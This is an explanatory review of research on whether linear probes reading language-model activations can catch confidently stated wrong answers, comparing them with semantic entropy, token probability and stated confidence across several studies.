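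To divide the values into high and low, they used the cut-off that minimises the total squared distance between each value and its group's average. For example, if four questions had entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.6, this total would be 0.85 with a cut after the first value, 0.23 after the second and 0.53 after the third. So 0 and 0.3 would count as low, and 1.0 and 1.6 as high. Splitting the questions in half worked almost as well.

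The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse at the last token of the question, before the model had generated anything. A system could therefore warn the user or send the question elsewhere without waiting for an answer. But a score from that position is the same for every answer the model might then sample, so it can't distinguish a lucky right answer from a wrong one.

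Kossen and colleagues checked whether the probe was tracking the model's uncertainty by giving Llama-2-7B a passage that contained the answer. The average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's scores fell too, although its training data included no such passages. Less reassuringly, the probes did very well even in early layers on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. This is probably because many of the questions ask for a yes or no. Those answers leave little room for different meanings, so a probe can predict low entropy just by recognising the question type.

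The semantic entropy probes had never been trained to detect wrong answers. When tested on this task with data from the same datasets as the training examples, they did worse than correctness probes for Llama-2-7B at most layers and on three of the four datasets. But averaged over datasets, their AUROC ranged from 0.020 below that of the correctness probes to 0.028 above it, depending on the model and answer length.

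On held-out tasks, the semantic entropy probes were ahead everywhere. Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others:

| Model and answer length | Semantic entropy probe's lead in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, short | 0.105 |
| Phi-3 Mini, short | 0.099 |
| Llama-2-70B, short | 0.079 |
| Llama-2-7B, short | 0.077 |
| Llama-3-70B, long | 0.062 |
| Llama-2-70B, long | 0.022 |

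They offer two explanations. The model's own uncertainty may be easier to read from its activations than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. Correctness probes may also learn things that only help on their training data, such as which subjects the model is bad at. Both seem plausible, and the experiments don't separate them. (A later section covers how probes cope with new subjects more generally.)

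This comparison is the wrong one for shared misses, though, because it counts all wrong answers, many of which vary from sample to sample. If the model wrongly answers "Chicago" ten times out of ten, the training data for a semantic entropy probe puts that answer in the same class as a fact the model knows well. The better the probe learns its task, the more reliably it will miss such errors. A correctness probe is trained on labels that mark these errors as wrong, but it may not find anything in the activations that corresponds to those labels.

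Later work has mostly treated semantic entropy probes as a way to estimate uncertainty with less computation, rather than as a general test for errors. Ciosek and colleagues describe them as classifiers trained to predict whether semantic entropy is above a threshold. Their own method instead reduces the sampling needed, matching the original method's detection with 59% of the samples. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), which trains probes to find invented names and other entities in longer texts, uses sampled semantic entropy as one of several baselines. More efficient estimates of semantic entropy still miss errors that the model repeats across samples, because semantic entropy is low when the sampled answers agree.

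### Looking for truth without labels

If people share the model's mistakes, their labels will contain them. Partly for this reason, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth in activations without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

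It starts by turning each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One obvious difference between their activations is the last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. It then fits a probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), by minimising

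[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second, the probe could answer 0.5 to everything:

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The result divides the texts into two groups but doesn't show which group is true. Burns and colleagues mostly used whichever assignment of true and false gave the higher accuracy, though they also outlined a way to decide without labels.

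On ten datasets and five older models, including GPT-J and T5, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Another test tried to mislead the model by placing wrongly answered questions before each new one. With UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, answer accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In this case at least, the activations still distinguished right answers from wrong ones when the model's output became less accurate.

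Properties other than truth can also be consistent in this way, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Any property that divides the questions in two can achieve a perfect loss, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If p(yes) is 1 and p(no) is 0 for questions that have the property, and the reverse for the rest, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. Both terms of the loss are then zero, so the loss doesn't favour truth over the other property.

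The proof shows that such probes exist, but training may not find them, and a linear probe on real activations can't express every property. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and gave the reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Unsupervised methods were supposed to find whether each review was positive, but they did no better than chance. Two simple clustering methods recovered the added word instead, and so did contrast-consistent search from many of its random starting points. In a more realistic version, the text said what an expert called Alice thought of each review, and the methods recovered her opinion.

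The Alice experiment seems especially relevant here. If a widely held belief can be more prominent in the activations than the truth, a method that looks for the most prominent consistent feature may find that belief instead. It would then give the same answer about Chicago as the reviewer.

Attempts to fix this problem haven't solved it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by normalising the activations, but acknowledges that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) instead searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from the others. This method did no better than guessing when the hidden rule was that poems mentioning the sun are better.

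Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of these methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On political claims from a fact-checking website, most methods detected the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. The methods also performed worse when nearly all the training examples were correct, as one would expect of outputs that a reviewer has already approved. No method did reliably well, and adding labelled easy examples or combining several probes helped only partly.

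### Readable doesn't mean used

If a probe separates right answers from wrong ones, the information can be decoded from the activations, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy by reading different directions, and accuracy doesn't show which of those directions, if any, affects what the model does. In Jayabahu's example from Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

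To test whether a model uses the direction a probe has found, researchers can shift activations along it and check whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark did this with false statements and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them true, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the output matched that for true statements. In Llama-2-13B, a direction from logistic regression on city statements scored 0.13. The direction from the average false activation to the average true one scored 0.77, although the two probes were similarly accurate as classifiers. In Llama-2-70B, the scores were much closer, at 0.55 and 0.58.

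The best direction for reading a feature from activations can be a poor one for changing it. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and truth adds some multiple of (1, 0) to it while the topic adds some multiple of (1, 1). Weighting the two numbers by (1, −1) and summing them isolates truth perfectly, because the topic's contribution cancels out. But adding (1, −1) to the activation is the same as adding 2 × (1, 0) and subtracting (1, 1), so it changes the topic as well as the truth. If true and false statements cover the same topics equally, the difference between their average activations points along (1, 0), the direction of truth.

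*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that probes fitted without regularisation can decode a feature well and still fail when researchers intervene along the probes' directions. It recommends choosing the regularisation penalty by its effect in interventions.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined which components of Gemma-2-9B's activations a truth probe reads when the prompt tells the model to answer falsely. Only about 12% of the components the probe weighted most were also among those that most affected the model's choice of "True" or "False". Removing components in both groups changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% when components important only to the probe were removed in the same way. The changed answers went almost entirely from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct. This was a small study of one model under instructions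 to deceive, so the exact figures are tentative.

Before saying that the model "believes" what a probe reads, one would at least want evidence that the same signal influences what the model says across many subjects and kinds of question. A probe's ability to label short statements about cities or Spanish words is much weaker evidence. If a probe flags "Chicago" as an error when the model is asked where Obama was born, this shows that the activations differ from those of typical correct answers in the probe's training data, but not that the model believes he was born in Honolulu.

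A probe can flag errors for an expert even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. The probe's score only has to correlate with errors on the outputs it will be applied to. But a feature that happens to correlate with errors in the training data may not do so elsewhere, and testing the probe on questions like those in its training data won't reveal this.

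## Do probes catch errors that the model states with confidence?

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B-Instruct 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and gave the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once. A correctness probe scored "Blaenavon" highest.

This is one of a few examples they selected, but they also counted how often it happened. They sampled 30 answers per question from four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Then they picked out the questions where one wrong answer made up at least half of the samples and the right answer appeared at least once. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this is how often each way of choosing an answer to those questions gave the right one:

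| Task | Model's default answer | Random pick from the 30 | Probe's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 11% | 15% | 53% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 10% | 20% | 82% |
| Working out who a pronoun refers to | 18% | 20% | 54% |

Comparing the probe with random picks probably overstates its gain. If all 29 "Caerleon" answers get similar scores, the probe is in effect choosing between two answers, and a score unrelated to truth could favour Blaenavon about half the time. A random pick from the 30 samples would be Blaenavon only 3% of the time. The pronoun questions typically have two candidate answers, so 54% may be no better than chance. The 82% on arithmetic is harder to explain this way.

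The probe also made some answers worse. With the base version of Mistral-7B, accuracy on trivia questions that the model mostly got right fell from 98% to 91% when the probe chose the answer. Across all trivia questions, the probe's choices were right 62% of the time, compared with 63% for the default answers. With the instruct version, the probe raised overall accuracy from 63% to 71%, while choosing the most common of the 30 answers gave 67%.

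Choosing between answers to the same question is easier than flagging a wrong one. The probe chooses correctly if it rates Caerleon as more likely to be wrong than Blaenavon, but to send Caerleon to an expert, it has to rate it as more likely to be wrong than most right answers to other questions. Orgad and colleagues also didn't ask the models how confident they were, though repeating an answer 29 times suggests confidence.

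### A large lead on mathematics problems

Yuan and colleagues did ask. They trained their probe on 100 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and had the model rate its confidence in each solution from 1 to 5. The table adds three other detectors to the AUROCs given earlier for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the solution | 0.953 |
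| Self-consistency (agreement among five sampled solutions) | 0.823 |
| P(True) (the model's probability that its own answer is true, when asked) | 0.721 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.718 |
| Token probability, over the whole solution | 0.676 |
| Stated confidence | 0.674 |

The model gave its wrong solutions an average rating of 4.55 and its right ones 4.87. One of the wrong ones answers how much milk 52 cows give in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. The model multiplied the daily total by 30 instead of 7 and rated its confidence 5 out of 5. The probe gave the solution an error score of 0.93. (An attentive reviewer would presumably have caught this one too.)

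Yuan and colleagues also report that 65% of wrong solutions had both a confidence rating of at least 4 and a probe score above 0.5. This is weak evidence that a probe can find errors that stated confidence misses, because the paper doesn't give the share of right solutions that meet the same two conditions.

The average ratings narrow it down a bit. For right solutions to average 4.87, at least 93% of them must have had a rating of 4 or 5, so nearly all right solutions met the confidence condition. What matters is how many of them the probe scored above 0.5, which depends on how good the probe is. Suppose the scores of right and wrong solutions follow two bell curves of equal width, and the probe flags 65% of the wrong ones. With 47% of solutions wrong, as for Qwen2.5-3B, the flags would look like this:

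| Probe's AUROC | Right solutions flagged | Flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.953 | 2% | 96% |
| 0.800 | 21% | 73% |
| 0.737 | 30% | 65% |

In the last row, 65% of flagged solutions are wrong, compared with 47% of all solutions. A detector with that 65% figure could be excellent or mediocre, depending on how many solutions are wrong overall.

### Which AUROC to believe

All three AUROCs in that table come from the same paper. The 0.953 is the cross-validated result on the 100 training problems, and on 200 new problems the same model's probe did just as well. Most of the other models that Yuan and colleagues tested on new problems had lower scores:

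| Model | Cross-validation on 100 problems | 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.884 | 0.852 |

The paper's highest figure, 0.977 for Qwen2.5-72B, comes from cross-validation alone. Such a figure can fall a lot, as the 1.5B model's did, from 0.918 to 0.724.

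Even for Qwen2.5-3B, another table gives 0.800 for a probe on the last token of the full solution, this time on 89 solutions. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.800 and 0.95, because Yuan and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.70 to 0.88 for a different score that also reached 0.800 on that sample.

One possible explanation is that some solutions were unfinished. The experiments capped solutions at 512 tokens in one setting and 1,024 in another. A solution that hits the cap before the final answer counts as wrong, and its last token comes from the middle of the working. A probe on the last token could then get a high AUROC by detecting which solutions are finished. This would also explain why the 72B model solved only 33% of the problems when the 3B model solved 53%, since a model that writes longer solutions would hit the cap more often. The paper doesn't report how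 many solutions reached the cap, so this is a guess. Repeating the test on only the finished solutions would show whether it is right.

### Wrong answers or hard questions?

Some of these AUROCs may also be high because the probe detects hard questions, as discussed earlier. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 5% of the easy ones and 95% of the hard ones wrong. A detector that flags every hard question and no easy one would have an AUROC of 0.95 without using any information about the answers.

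To check for this, Yuan and colleagues had models solve each of 50 problems five times, and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, which such a detector couldn't tell apart. They report the differences in average probe score as Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the spread of the scores. Assuming bell curves again, d converts to an approximate AUROC:

| Model | Problems with both right and wrong solutions | d | Approximate AUROC |
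|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83 for the significant effects, which doesn't match its table. For Qwen2.5-3B, an AUROC of about 0.95 across problems falls to roughly 0.65 within them. There seems to be some signal about the particular solution, but most of the 0.95 may come from the problem. The samples are small, and the negative value for the DeepSeek model could easily be due to chance.

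Another experiment in the paper supports the same conclusion. Yuan and colleagues sampled 12 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B and kept the one with the lowest error score from the probe. This gave the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random solution, 75% for a majority vote, and 88% for a perfect choice. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's choice was slightly worse than a random one. Orgad and colleagues had more success choosing between answers with a probe, perhaps because theirs read the answer itself rather than the end of a long solution.

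*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found more mixed results. Early in the model's reasoning, activations added little to predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included question difficulty and easily computed signals such as length and token probability. But they still distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question.

A probe that only detects hard questions can still be useful, since errors are more common on them. But it also flags correct answers to hard questions for expert review, and it misses errors on questions that look easy to everyone, such as Obama's birthplace.

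### When the model checks its own answer

Asking the model to check its answer is another way to look for errors without much computation. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly with Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered each question and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A new prompt then showed the model its answer, followed by a line break and a request to say whether the answer was correct (Y or N). Finally, the model could give a second answer.

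The AUROC for predicting whether the first answer was right was 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.76 for token probability. In the check, the model answered Y for 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so the check wrongly flags only 2% of right answers but misses about two thirds of the errors.

Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the line break, which the model computes before it reads the request to check. The probe's task was to predict whether the model would say Y or N. Among the 1,764 wrong answers, the AUROCs were:

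| Predictor of the model's Y or N | AUROC, wrong answers only |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.53 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 |
| Both combined | 0.72 |
| Probe | 0.96 |

Every answer in this comparison is wrong, so the AUROC of 0.96 measures how well the probe separates errors that the model will reject from errors that it will endorse, not how well it separates wrong answers from right ones. Across all answers, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the model's Y or N, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. A probe that predicted the model's Y or N perfectly would flag the same answers as the check and miss the same 68% of errors.

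Still, the activations did contain some information about the errors that the model endorsed. When allowed to answer again, the model changed 27% of these errors, and a probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.56 for the behavioural signals. Some endorsed errors are apparently less settled than others. Using this to flag errors would require evidence that endorsed errors also look less settled than endorsed right answers.

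When the model changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right about a third of the time. A probe trained to predict which changes would fix the error did not do very well, scoring 0.61, but the behavioural signals combined were no better than chance. In the same test on Qwen2.5-7B, the probe scored 0.68 and the other signals scored 0.58.

When asked to check answers on a subset of 1,929 questions, Gemma endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers, but only 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o. That makes sense, because the model's own error is the answer it found most likely. If the same association drives both the answer and the check, asking the model again won't help much, and neither will a probe that predicts what it would reply.

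### When token probability does better

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared probes with token probability on 500 trivia questions. The probe was ahead on the two smallest models and behind on all five models from 410 million parameters up:

| Model | Parameters | Probe | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
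| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

(The paper's text gives token probability larger leads on the last two models, 0.157 and 0.087, than its table supports.)

The comparison wasn't quite even, because token probability covered the whole response while the probe used activations from a single position among the first five, starting just before the answer. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe's performance depends heavily on the position. On trivia with Mistral-7B-Instruct, their probe had an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the last token of the answer, such as the end of "Blaenavon" in a longer sentence. The best output-level measure in their main comparison, the lowest raw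 score among the answer's tokens, reached 0.75, which beat the probe at the end of the response but not at the end of the answer.

Even so, probes don't have a clear advantage in every case. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe led by only 0.83 to 0.79 at the best position. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports near ties on programming problems. For DiffuCoder, a model that writes code by gradually filling in masked text, the probe scored 0.842 and an entropy measure of the output probabilities scored 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe scored 0.677, slightly below token probability at 0.703.

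Roy and colleagues see early warning, before the model writes anything, as the probe's main advantage, but the difficulty problem then applies in full.

### Why stated confidence is easy to beat

Stated confidence can carry some information about correctness and still rank answers only coarsely, because many answers get the same rating. Suppose Qwen2.5-3B had given only ratings of 4 and 5 in the mathematics experiment. To match the reported averages, it would have had to give a 5 to 55% of its wrong solutions and 87% of its right ones. Counting ties as half, the AUROC would be 0.66, close to the 0.674 that Yuan and colleagues measured. Token probability doesn't have this limit, since it can take a different value for almost every answer.

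In a more extreme case, Goel and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence in a fixed format on their arithmetic chains. The models gave only two different ratings, and the error rates at the two were indistinguishable. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that ratings also change with the wording of the request, so a probe that outperforms the ratings from one wording might not outperform those from a better one.

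Stated confidence is an even weaker predictor of errors when only confident outputs are considered. If the model rated all of those outputs 5, stated confidence has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so any detector that does better than chance will beat it. Token probability can still vary among those outputs.

A fair test of token probability should also look beyond its average over a whole solution, which can hide the one token that matters. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, and the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of them except one digit, which gets 0.5. The geometric mean, the average researchers normally use, is 0.987, close to the 0.99 of a solution with no doubtful digit, while the minimum is 0.5. This may partly explain why token probability did no better than stated confidence in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, which used the score for the whole solution.

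Even the best confidence measure will miss some errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes wrong answers that models give with high token probability and low semantic entropy, even though they have the knowledge to answer correctly. A probe would be most valuable for these errors, if it can detect them.

### Comparing detectors on confident answers only

A probe's overall AUROC can be well above chance even if the probe cannot tell confident errors from confident right answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 60 confident errors and 40 hesitant ones, suppose 850 of the right answers are confident and 50 are hesitant. A probe that only recognises hesitation would have an AUROC of 0.67 overall but 0.5 among the confident outputs.

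*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to the comparison needed. Wang tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on about 6,100 questions from FinQA, which ask for calculations based on company filings, such as the percentage change in revenue. Each model gave a default answer to each question, then answered it eight more times with some randomness. Wang called the default answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of confident answers were wrong.

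| Answers included | Probe | Best single output-level signal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.73–0.79 | up to 0.73 |
| Confident only | 0.68–0.77 | 0.55–0.63 |

The output-level signals were P(True) and token probability, measured over both the whole response and the final answer. Wang also trained classifiers to combine these signals, using the same labels as the probe, so that the probe would not have an advantage just from being trained on the task. The probe beat the best combination by 0.02 to 0.08 on all answers and by 0.11 to 0.16 on the confident ones. Compared with the mathematics result, this is better evidence that activations add information where the model's output gives little warning of an error.

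Some of that lead may again come from recognising hard questions. A probe that read the activations before the model began its answer recovered most of the advantage, and reading the answer as well added at most 0.04. The wording and layout of the text also affect a probe's score. On a pilot set of 800 questions, Wang trained the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and it still reached 0.625. He suggests judging the other probes against about 0.63 instead of 0.5, and by that standard an AUROC of 0.68 is only a small improvement.

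Wang also selected answers by their agreement across samples, not by stated confidence. To find out whether probes catch errors that the model states with confidence, a study would have to select outputs by their stated confidence, and then report the probe's AUROC and false-alarm rate within that group. It would also need to compare the probe with every cheap alternative on the same outputs:

| Comparison | What the probe's lead would rule out |
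|---|---|
| Stated confidence, P(True), and token probability at the answer, alone and in a trained combination | The model's output already contains the signal |
| Answer length, and whether the answer is finished | The probe detects the form of the answer |
| A probe that reads only the question | The probe detects hard questions |
| The same probe on a model with random weights | The probe detects surface features of the text |

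The comparison should also include self-consistency if generating the extra samples is practical. The length check matters because in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), one probe did no better than a simple length-based rule at locating where a model's reasoning had gone wrong.

Such a study needs more errors than most of these experiments had. Qwen2.5-3B solved roughly 94 of Yuan and colleagues' 200 test problems incorrectly. With that many errors, an AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.77. This is precise enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.95 from the 0.67 of stated confidence, but not to distinguish 0.70 from a good output-level baseline at 0.65.

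## Which confident errors leave activations like those of correct answers?

A model can give the wrong birthplace because it has learned nothing about the person and is guessing, or because it strongly associates the person with another city. The two answers can sound equally confident. A probe that detects guesses but misses false associations would still score well on a test made up mostly of guesses.

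Cheang and colleagues separated these two kinds of error and tested detectors on each. They took facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences such as "The birth date of [name] is". The sentences covered only fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates.

### Sorting guesses from false associations

A model's activations at one token draw on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the person's name, so that the model had to complete the sentence without knowing who it was about. They then measured how much its probabilities for the next word changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

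JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ × (H(P) + H(Q))

P is the set of probabilities without the block, Q is the set with it, and M is the average of the two. H is the entropy, −Σ p × ln p, which has the same form as semantic entropy but sums over words. The divergence is 0 if the block changes nothing, and at most ln 2 (about 0.69).

In the made-up Obama example, the model assigned 0.7 to "Chicago", 0.2 to "Honolulu" and 0.1 to everything else. If blocking the name changes these to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the divergence is 0.42. For a person the model knows nothing about, it might assign 0.06 to "Portland" with the name visible and 0.05 with it blocked, and the divergence would be below 0.001.

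A wrong answer counted as an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise:

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's, but the share was much higher for questions about well-known people. When Llama was asked about the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of its answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the people with the most views, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, so nearly 30% of the errors about them were associated. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, they will see associated errors more often than the overall share suggests.

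### The same recall with a wrong result

Cheang and colleagues build on a three-stage account of factual recall by Geva and colleagues (2023). In this account, early layers build up information about the subject at the tokens of its name. Attention in the middle layers then carries this information to the last token of the sentence, and later layers turn it into an answer.

Associated errors seem to go through the same stages as correct answers. In Llama-3-8B, the activations at the person's name were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, and up to about 5% smaller for unassociated errors. At the last token, the activations for different unassociated errors stayed similar to one another, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 by layer 25, probably because they mostly reflected the wording of the sentence. For associated errors and correct answers, the similarity fell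 to about 0.2 as information about each person reached that token.

Some of this resemblance follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. They classed an error as associated if the name affected it at least as much as it affects a typical correct answer, so other measures of the name's influence will tend to be similar for the two groups. The tests of detectors are more informative, because a probe that could detect truth directly should have separated associated errors from correct answers however the errors were sorted.

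For each kind of error, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B:

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
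| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

On Mistral-7B, the last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.63 for associated errors and 0.92 for unassociated ones. On both models, token probability did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers, so by that measure the models were equally confident in both.

An overall AUROC can hide this difference. When several kinds of error are tested against the same correct answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common that kind is. If a single probe could match both last-token figures, its AUROC on Llama's natural mix of errors would be 0.89, even though it would do poorly on one error in six.

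The choice of cut-off doesn't solve the problem either:

| Cut-off | Unassociated errors: detection / false alarms | Associated errors: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% / 17% | 70% / 42% |
| 0.5 | 87% / 8% | 60% / 32% |
| 0.9 | 84% / 4% | 43% / 23% |

If these rates held for 1,000 answers about the most popular people, about 520 would be correct and 140 would be associated errors. At a cut-off of 0.9, the probe trained on associated errors would flag about 61 of these errors and 119 correct answers. An expert would have to check about two correct answers for each associated error found.

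Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while still answering those it had got right. It then refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. That was about the same as its refusal rate on questions it had been able to answer correctly, 29.5%. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of the questions that led to them.

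The AUROC of 0.69 is still above chance, so the activations may contain a weak sign of associated errors. But if, for instance, the model makes more associated errors about spouses than about birth dates, the probe may again just be detecting harder questions. Testing the probe separately on each kind of fact would help settle this.

The study included neither stated confidence nor human reviewers. Both models were base versions, without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. The results therefore identify a kind of error that is hard to detect with probes, but they don't show how often such errors come with high stated confidence or how often reviewers miss them.

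### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model that connects Obama with Chicago may also be able to answer "Honolulu" when asked where he was born, but sorting errors by attention doesn't show whether it can. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studied errors on questions that the model had shown it could answer, and measured how many of these errors the model made with high certainty.

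Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question six times, once with the default answer and five times with some randomness. A question counted as known if all six answers matched the answer key. Each model met this standard on about two thirds of one set of trivia questions and a third of a harder set, Natural Questions. The models got most of the rest wrong all six times.

The researchers then asked the known questions again with a different introduction, and the models got between 4% and 14% of them wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate".

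To check the six-answer test's split between known and unknown questions, Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' activations from the average for wrong answers towards the average for correct ones. On the trivia questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The difference supports the test, although most errors remained in both groups.

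They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated correct answers from errors, using equal numbers of both. These are the shares of Mistral-7B's errors on known questions that counted as high-certainty:

| Measure | Base model: trivia / Natural Questions | Chat-trained model: trivia / Natural Questions |
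|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 18% / 40% | 22% / 29% |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 18% / 42% | 22% / 27% |
| Semantic entropy | 11% / 20% | 23% / 31% |

Across all the models, the shares ranged from 9% to 43%. "High certainty" overstates the models' confidence in some of these errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found a range of 10% to 40%, but its cut-off for Mistral-7B on trivia was a probability of only 0.5. The results for chat-trained models are more worrying. In one comparison, about a fifth of the base model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat-trained model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

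The high-certainty errors don't seem to be random. Simhi and colleagues compared the sets of errors that Mistral-7B made on Natural Questions after different introductions. About 41% of the questions in two sets of high-certainty errors appeared in both, compared with 14% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. Certainty was also similar in Gemma-2-27B and the smaller Gemma-2-9B, so a threefold increase in size didn't remove the problem.

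### Why good average results don't carry over

Methods that look for low certainty miss errors made with high certainty almost by definition, but they can still do well on average. For example, if a model is uncertain in 80 of its 100 errors and certain in the other 20, a method that catches 85% of the first group and 10% of the second catches 70 errors overall but misses 18 of the 20 made with certainty.

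Simhi and colleagues found that methods based on sampled answers and on entropy did well overall but much worse on high-certainty errors. Prompting the model to reflect on its answer did worst. Linear probes on the activations did only slightly worse on these errors than overall. The researchers then trained probes on data in which high-certainty errors were more common, and these probes caught 1% to 5% more of those errors than existing methods did. The gain is small, and a higher detection rate doesn't necessarily mean a better probe, since a probe can raise its rate simply by flagging more answers.

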